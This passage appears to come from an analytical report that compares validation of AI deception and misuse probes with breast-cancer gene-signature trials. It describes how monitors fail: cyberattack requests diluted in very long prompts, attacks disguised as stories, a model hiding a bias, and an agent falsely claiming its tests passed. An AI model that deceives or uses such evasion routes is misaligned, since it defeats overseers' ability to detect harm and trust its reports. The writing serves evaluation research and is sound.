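These limits assume that the cases are independent and resemble those the probe will be used on later. If the 30 cases came from three settings, and the probe tends to catch either all or none of the cases in a setting, the test effectively has only three independent cases, and the limit rises to 63%.

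How bad responses are found can also make them unrepresentative. Tyagi and Heimersheim give two reasons why a developer might have few confirmed cases of misalignment: safety training may have worked, or the model may misbehave only rarely or when it believes nobody will catch it. In the second situation, the 30 known cases are the ones somebody noticed, and they may be easier to detect than the rest, which the 9.5% limit does not account for.

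### What a silent probe can show

When the probe raises no alarm, a response is less likely to be bad, although that was already very unlikely. In the table above, one in 10,000 responses is bad overall, compared with only five of the 989,906 unflagged responses, or about one in 198,000.

People usually want to draw a conclusion about the whole model, and here silence is worth less. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model systematically deceives its users. The auditor also thinks there is a 30% chance that, if it does, its deception is of a kind the probe can't detect at all. Otherwise the probe would sooner or later raise an alarm that reviewers confirm. After a great many responses and no confirmed alarm, the chance that the model is deceptive is

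(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3%

The probe's silence has reduced the auditor's estimate by about two thirds. Another million responses without an alarm would not reduce it further, because a probe that cannot detect this kind of deception will stay silent however long it runs. Only evidence about the 30% could lower the estimate more.

Monitors do fail in this way. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and it missed 14% of new short ones. When they hid the requests in prompts of up to about a million tokens, it missed 99%. The probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so a request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 has only 1/9,000 of the weight. The probe also wrongly flagged just 0.5% of harmless long prompts, so an operator who watched only the number of alarms would have seen few and could have thought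 it was working well.

An operator can support a narrower claim about how often one kind of lie occurs. Suppose a probe catches at least 90% of such lies, and reviewers find none among the responses it flags out of a million. At 95% confidence, that kind of lie occurs at most 3/0.9, or about 3.3, times per million responses. This bound assumes that the reviewers didn't dismiss a real lie by mistake, and with a false positive rate of 1%, they would have had about 10,000 false alarms to check. The bound also wouldn't cover other kinds of lie.

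To conclude that a model is not deceptive, the auditor would need results on many kinds of deception, preferably devised by people who did not help build the probe. By the earlier calculation, the probe would have to succeed on 30 different kinds to bring the share it misses below about 10%. Even that assumes the 30 are a fair sample of all the ways a model might deceive, and nobody has a list of those ways to sample from. The auditor would also need to have observed the model where it had a reason to deceive. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues' model, which denied its bias towards a cloud provider, set off the probe only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer.

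### Three standards for a medical test

The Institute of Medicine committee distinguished between validating a test and showing that it is useful. Its distinctions translate fairly directly to probes.

| Standard | Question for a gene signature | Question for a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical validity | Does the laboratory measure the genes accurately and consistently? | Does the same response get the same score on different hardware and software? |
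| Clinical validity | Is the score related to the patient's condition or outcome? | Does the score separate bad responses from good ones where the operator will use it? |
| Clinical utility | Do patients do better when doctors use the test? | Does the operator prevent more harm, or the same harm at lower cost? |

The committee considered a randomized trial the ideal evidence of clinical utility, but accepted that a new trial is not always feasible and that researchers can sometimes use specimens from earlier trials instead.

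An accurate test can fail the last standard if nobody can act on the result, or if the same information is easier to get another way. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) describes both problems in probes for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In models with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations at least as well as the probes did. Researchers then tried to correct the errors by adjusting the activations, and failed in all seven models they tested. Probes still have a narrow use, according to the paper, because they can raise a flag before the model has written anything, when there is no output to check.

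In cancer, a signature may forecast which patients will relapse without identifying those whom chemotherapy would help. Doctors call the first kind of information prognostic and the second predictive. A patient deciding whether to have chemotherapy mainly needs predictive information, although a very low risk of relapse can be enough to decide against treatment, because chemotherapy could reduce that risk only slightly.

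### MINDACT: testing a signature where it changes the decision

The 70-gene signature of van 't Veer and colleagues became the commercial test MammaPrint. *70-Gene Signature as an Aid to Treatment Decisions in Early-Stage Breast Cancer* reports MINDACT, a trial of whether the test helps doctors choose patients for chemotherapy. The trial enrolled 6,693 women in nine European countries between 2007 and 2011, according to *Multigene signatures for early breast cancer in clinical practice*.

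Researchers rated each woman's risk twice, once with the signature and once from clinical facts such as tumour size and grade. Women at low risk on both ratings went without chemotherapy, and women at high risk on both received it. When the ratings disagreed, the researchers randomly assigned the woman to receive chemotherapy or not.

The main question was whether women with high clinical risk but low genomic risk, whom doctors would ordinarily have treated, could safely go without chemotherapy. The researchers decided in advance that, among those who did, the share alive after five years with no cancer elsewhere in the body had to be convincingly above 92%. It was 94.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 92.5% to 96.2%, so the signature passed.

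This standard compares untreated women with a fixed number, so it shows that they did well, but they might have done slightly better with chemotherapy. In the randomized comparison, the five-year figure was about 1.5 percentage points higher with chemotherapy. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to settle whether a difference of that size was real. *The PROMISe to increase precision in adjuvant therapy for early breast cancer* weighs this difference against the harms of chemotherapy, which causes severe heart failure in about 0.5% of patients and acute leukaemia in another 0.5%. Given a possible benefit and risks of this size, a woman could reasonably choose chemotherapy or decline it.

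The evidence is even weaker for women in this group whose cancer had reached one to three lymph nodes. According to *Gene expression profiling tests to guide adjuvant chemotherapy decisions*, 91.2% of those assigned to chemotherapy and 89.9% of the others were alive without distant spread after eight years. The confidence interval for chemotherapy's effect ranges from cutting the risk by about half to raising it by more than a third.

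Longer follow-up also showed that chemotherapy raised the eight-year figure by 5.0 percentage points among women aged 50 or younger but did not benefit older women. American Society of Clinical Oncology guidelines therefore do not recommend MammaPrint for the younger group. *The Role of Nodes and Nodal Assessment in Diagnosis, Treatment and Prediction* notes that NICE, which advises the British health service, does not recommend MammaPrint because it is not cost-effective.

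MINDACT's design would suit a comparison between a probe and a text monitor. MINDACT randomized only the women for whom the signature and the clinical rating disagreed, because for everyone else the signature would not have changed the treatment. An operator could run both monitors on all its traffic and have reviewers study the responses that only one flags.

### TAILORx: how much worse is acceptable

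*Adjuvant Chemotherapy Guided by a 21-Gene Expression Assay in Breast Cancer* (Sparano, Gray and colleagues, 2018) reported the results of TAILORx, a trial of Oncotype DX. It enrolled 10,273 women whose tumours had hormone receptors, were HER2-negative and had not reached the lymph nodes. The trial used cut-offs of 11 and 26 instead of the test's usual 18 and 31. The researchers assigned women who scored 10 or lower to hormonal treatment only, and women who scored 26 or higher to both hormonal treatment and chemotherapy. The main analysis covered the 6,711 women in between, whom they randomly assigned to hormonal treatment with or without chemotherapy.

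| After nine years, women with scores of 11 to 25 | Hormonal treatment only | With chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Alive, with no invasive recurrence or new cancer | 83.3% | 84.3% |
| No recurrence elsewhere in the body | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Alive | 93.9% | 93.8% |

No trial can prove that two treatments are exactly equal, and a small one may find no significant difference simply because it is small. Sparano and colleagues therefore decided beforehand that a fall in the first measure from 90% to 87% after five years would be unacceptable. That fall corresponds to a 32% higher rate of recurrence, new cancer or death. The observed rate without chemotherapy was 8% higher, with a confidence interval from 6% lower to 24% higher.

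Of the women assigned to chemotherapy, 18% did not receive it, which made the two groups more alike and could have hidden a benefit. The researchers had enlarged the trial to allow for this. When they compared women by the treatment they actually had, the rate was 14% higher without chemotherapy, and the upper end of the interval was 31% higher, just below the limit. That comparison is less reliable because the women who declined chemotherapy may have differed from those who accepted it.

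Younger women were an exception. Among those aged 50 or younger, chemotherapy was associated with 1.6 percentage points fewer distant recurrences after nine years at scores of 16 to 20, and 6.5 points fewer at scores of 21 to 25. Overall survival was similar with or without chemotherapy. Sparano and colleagues suggest that chemotherapy may help these women partly by bringing on early menopause, which lowers oestrogen. If so, drugs that suppress the ovaries might bring a similar benefit. They regard the age analysis as exploratory, but MINDACT later found a similar pattern with a different signature.

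The trial randomized only women with middle scores. No one with a very low score was assigned to chemotherapy, so the trial could not compare treatments for these women. Only about 3% of them had a distant recurrence within nine years. For high scores, the evidence that chemotherapy helps comes from tissue stored during earlier trials.

The cut-off also does not work for some other patients. In a later trial, RxPONDER, premenopausal women whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes did better with chemotherapy even if they scored 25 or lower, according to *Favorable locoregional control in clinically node-negative hormone-receptor positive breast cancer*. Chemotherapy did not improve outcomes for postmenopausal women in that trial.

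Despite these limits, both signatures held up in prospective trials, a stage most signatures from the same period never reached. Sparano and colleagues estimate that Oncotype DX could let up to 85% of women with this kind of early breast cancer avoid chemotherapy. Neither trial clearly showed that its signature predicts who benefits from chemotherapy, a point *Using Breast Cancer Gene Expression Signatures in Clinical Practice* makes about MINDACT. The signatures were useful mainly because they identified women whose risk was already low.

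TAILORx enrolled its first patient in 2006, and the researchers had to wait until 2018 for the 835 recurrences, new cancers and deaths that their plan required. Few language models stay in service anywhere near that long.

### Monitors for high-stakes requests

Probe researchers have come closest to such evidence in monitoring user requests. Dangerous requests appear in real traffic, researchers can pay people to write more, and a reviewer can usually judge a request by reading it.

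McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, such as those involving medical or investment advice, in which the model's output could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for conversations written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six other datasets, where the average AUROC was above 0.91. At a 1% false positive rate, though, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best text monitor. They concluded that neither was good enough to act alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

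How useful the 43% is depends on the base rate of high-stakes conversations. If 5% of conversations are high-stakes, about 69% of the probe's alarms would be real. If one in 10,000 is, about one alarm in 234 would be real.

The test data were probably easier to classify than live traffic. The researchers discarded conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or was unsure about, which an operator can't do in real use. The probe also made some crude mistakes. It classed a question about fetching a food delivery through the "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

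McKenzie and colleagues recommend using a probe as a first filter, followed by a monitor that uses more compute. In their version, the second monitor checks the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median. With one fine-tuned text monitor, checking 40% of the conversations this way worked as well as using that monitor on all of them. But choosing conversations near the median makes sense only because half of their test conversations were high-stakes, which puts the median near the boundary between the classes. If only one response in 10,000 is bad, the median response is ordinary, so an operator would have to send the highest-scoring responses to the second monitor instead.

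### Probes in deployed models

Kramár and colleagues, whose work led to probes in Google's Gemini products, needed a threshold that suited many kinds of prompt. They gave each type of error a weight and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average error on validation data. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt got a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about computer security 2. The weights reflect how rare attacks are and a judgement that people asking about security can tolerate more false alarms than other users.

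They then applied the threshold to test data from different sources. The table compares their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to classify the same text.

| Test prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless very long prompts | False alarm | 1.2% | 0.7% |
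| Short attack requests | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over a conversation | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model disguised as stories | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

At the same threshold, false positive rates differed almost tenfold between coding requests and security questions, so a single rate for the whole monitor would depend heavily on the mix of requests the operator receives. If one coding request in 10,000 were a short attack, about one in 78 of the probe's alarms would be real, compared with one in 34 for Flash. That difference comes entirely from a gap in false positive rates (0.7% for the probe and 0.3% for Flash) that might look negligible in a results table.

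The probe takes so little compute that it can be useful without outperforming Flash. When Kramár and colleagues sent Flash only the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, the combination had a lower weighted error than either alone, although the error estimates were uncertain enough that this ranking could change.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from live traffic for a system built to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores each exchange as Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the response.

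The system ran in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without interfering with it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the final refusal rate was 0.05%. Acting alone at that threshold, the probe would have blocked about 55,000 exchanges per million instead of 500. An earlier two-stage system that used only text classifiers refused 0.036% of traffic but needed about eight times as much computation.

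Cunningham and colleagues set each monitor to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system. The probe alone did almost as well as the fine-tuned text classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either, apparently because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. The researchers chose the combination's weights using the test data, which favours the combination, but equal weights did about as well, so this probably made little difference.

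Nobody checked every exchange in the live traffic, so the 0.05% is an upper limit on wrongful refusals, and the number of dangerous exchanges that got through is unknown. The evidence about misses comes from the hired attackers, who made roughly 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found one attack that drew harmful detail on most of the target questions. That rate, 0.005 per thousand attempts, was the lowest for any of the systems. But a single success is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.024 per thousand at 95% confidence, which is above the 0.019 measured for Anthropic's older system. The result is encouraging but doesn't show that the new system is harder to break.

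These studies measure accuracy and cost, but none shows that adding a probe reduces harm, as clinical utility would require. An operator could test this by randomly assigning conversations to a text monitor with or without a probe. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and the probe raises the share caught from 80% to 90%. The trial would need about 13 million conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company might collect that many in days. Running both monitors on the same conversations would require fewer conversations, but it couldn't show whether users behave differently when the system blocks more of their requests.

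### Hidden deception has no survival curve

A trial of a deception probe would lack much of this. There are few confirmed cases, and researchers often can't agree on which responses count as deceptive. Training a model may also change what a probe measures in it, a problem that doesn't arise in the same form with tumours.

The biggest gap is that no one may ever discover the lies a probe misses. Even after years of use with no recorded misses, an operator could not tell whether the probe had caught every lie or none. By contrast, if Oncotype DX gave a woman a wrongly low score, her cancer might return, and the TAILORx researchers would count it.

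Some deception leaves evidence that can be found later. If an agent falsely reports that its code passed every test, the code may fail in use. An operator could store the probe's scores, or the activations, and look them up when someone discovers such a failure, much as Oncotype DX's developers used stored tissue. Stored activations would also let researchers try a new probe on old incidents. But both approaches would be limited to incidents that somebody had discovered.

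The closest equivalent to TAILORx would be a trial of whether responses the probe doesn't flag can safely go unreviewed. An operator would randomly assign some unflagged responses to full human review, as the cancer researchers randomly assigned some women to chemotherapy. If one unflagged response in 198,000 were bad, as in the earlier example, reviewers would have to read about 590,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad response, and they might not recognize it.
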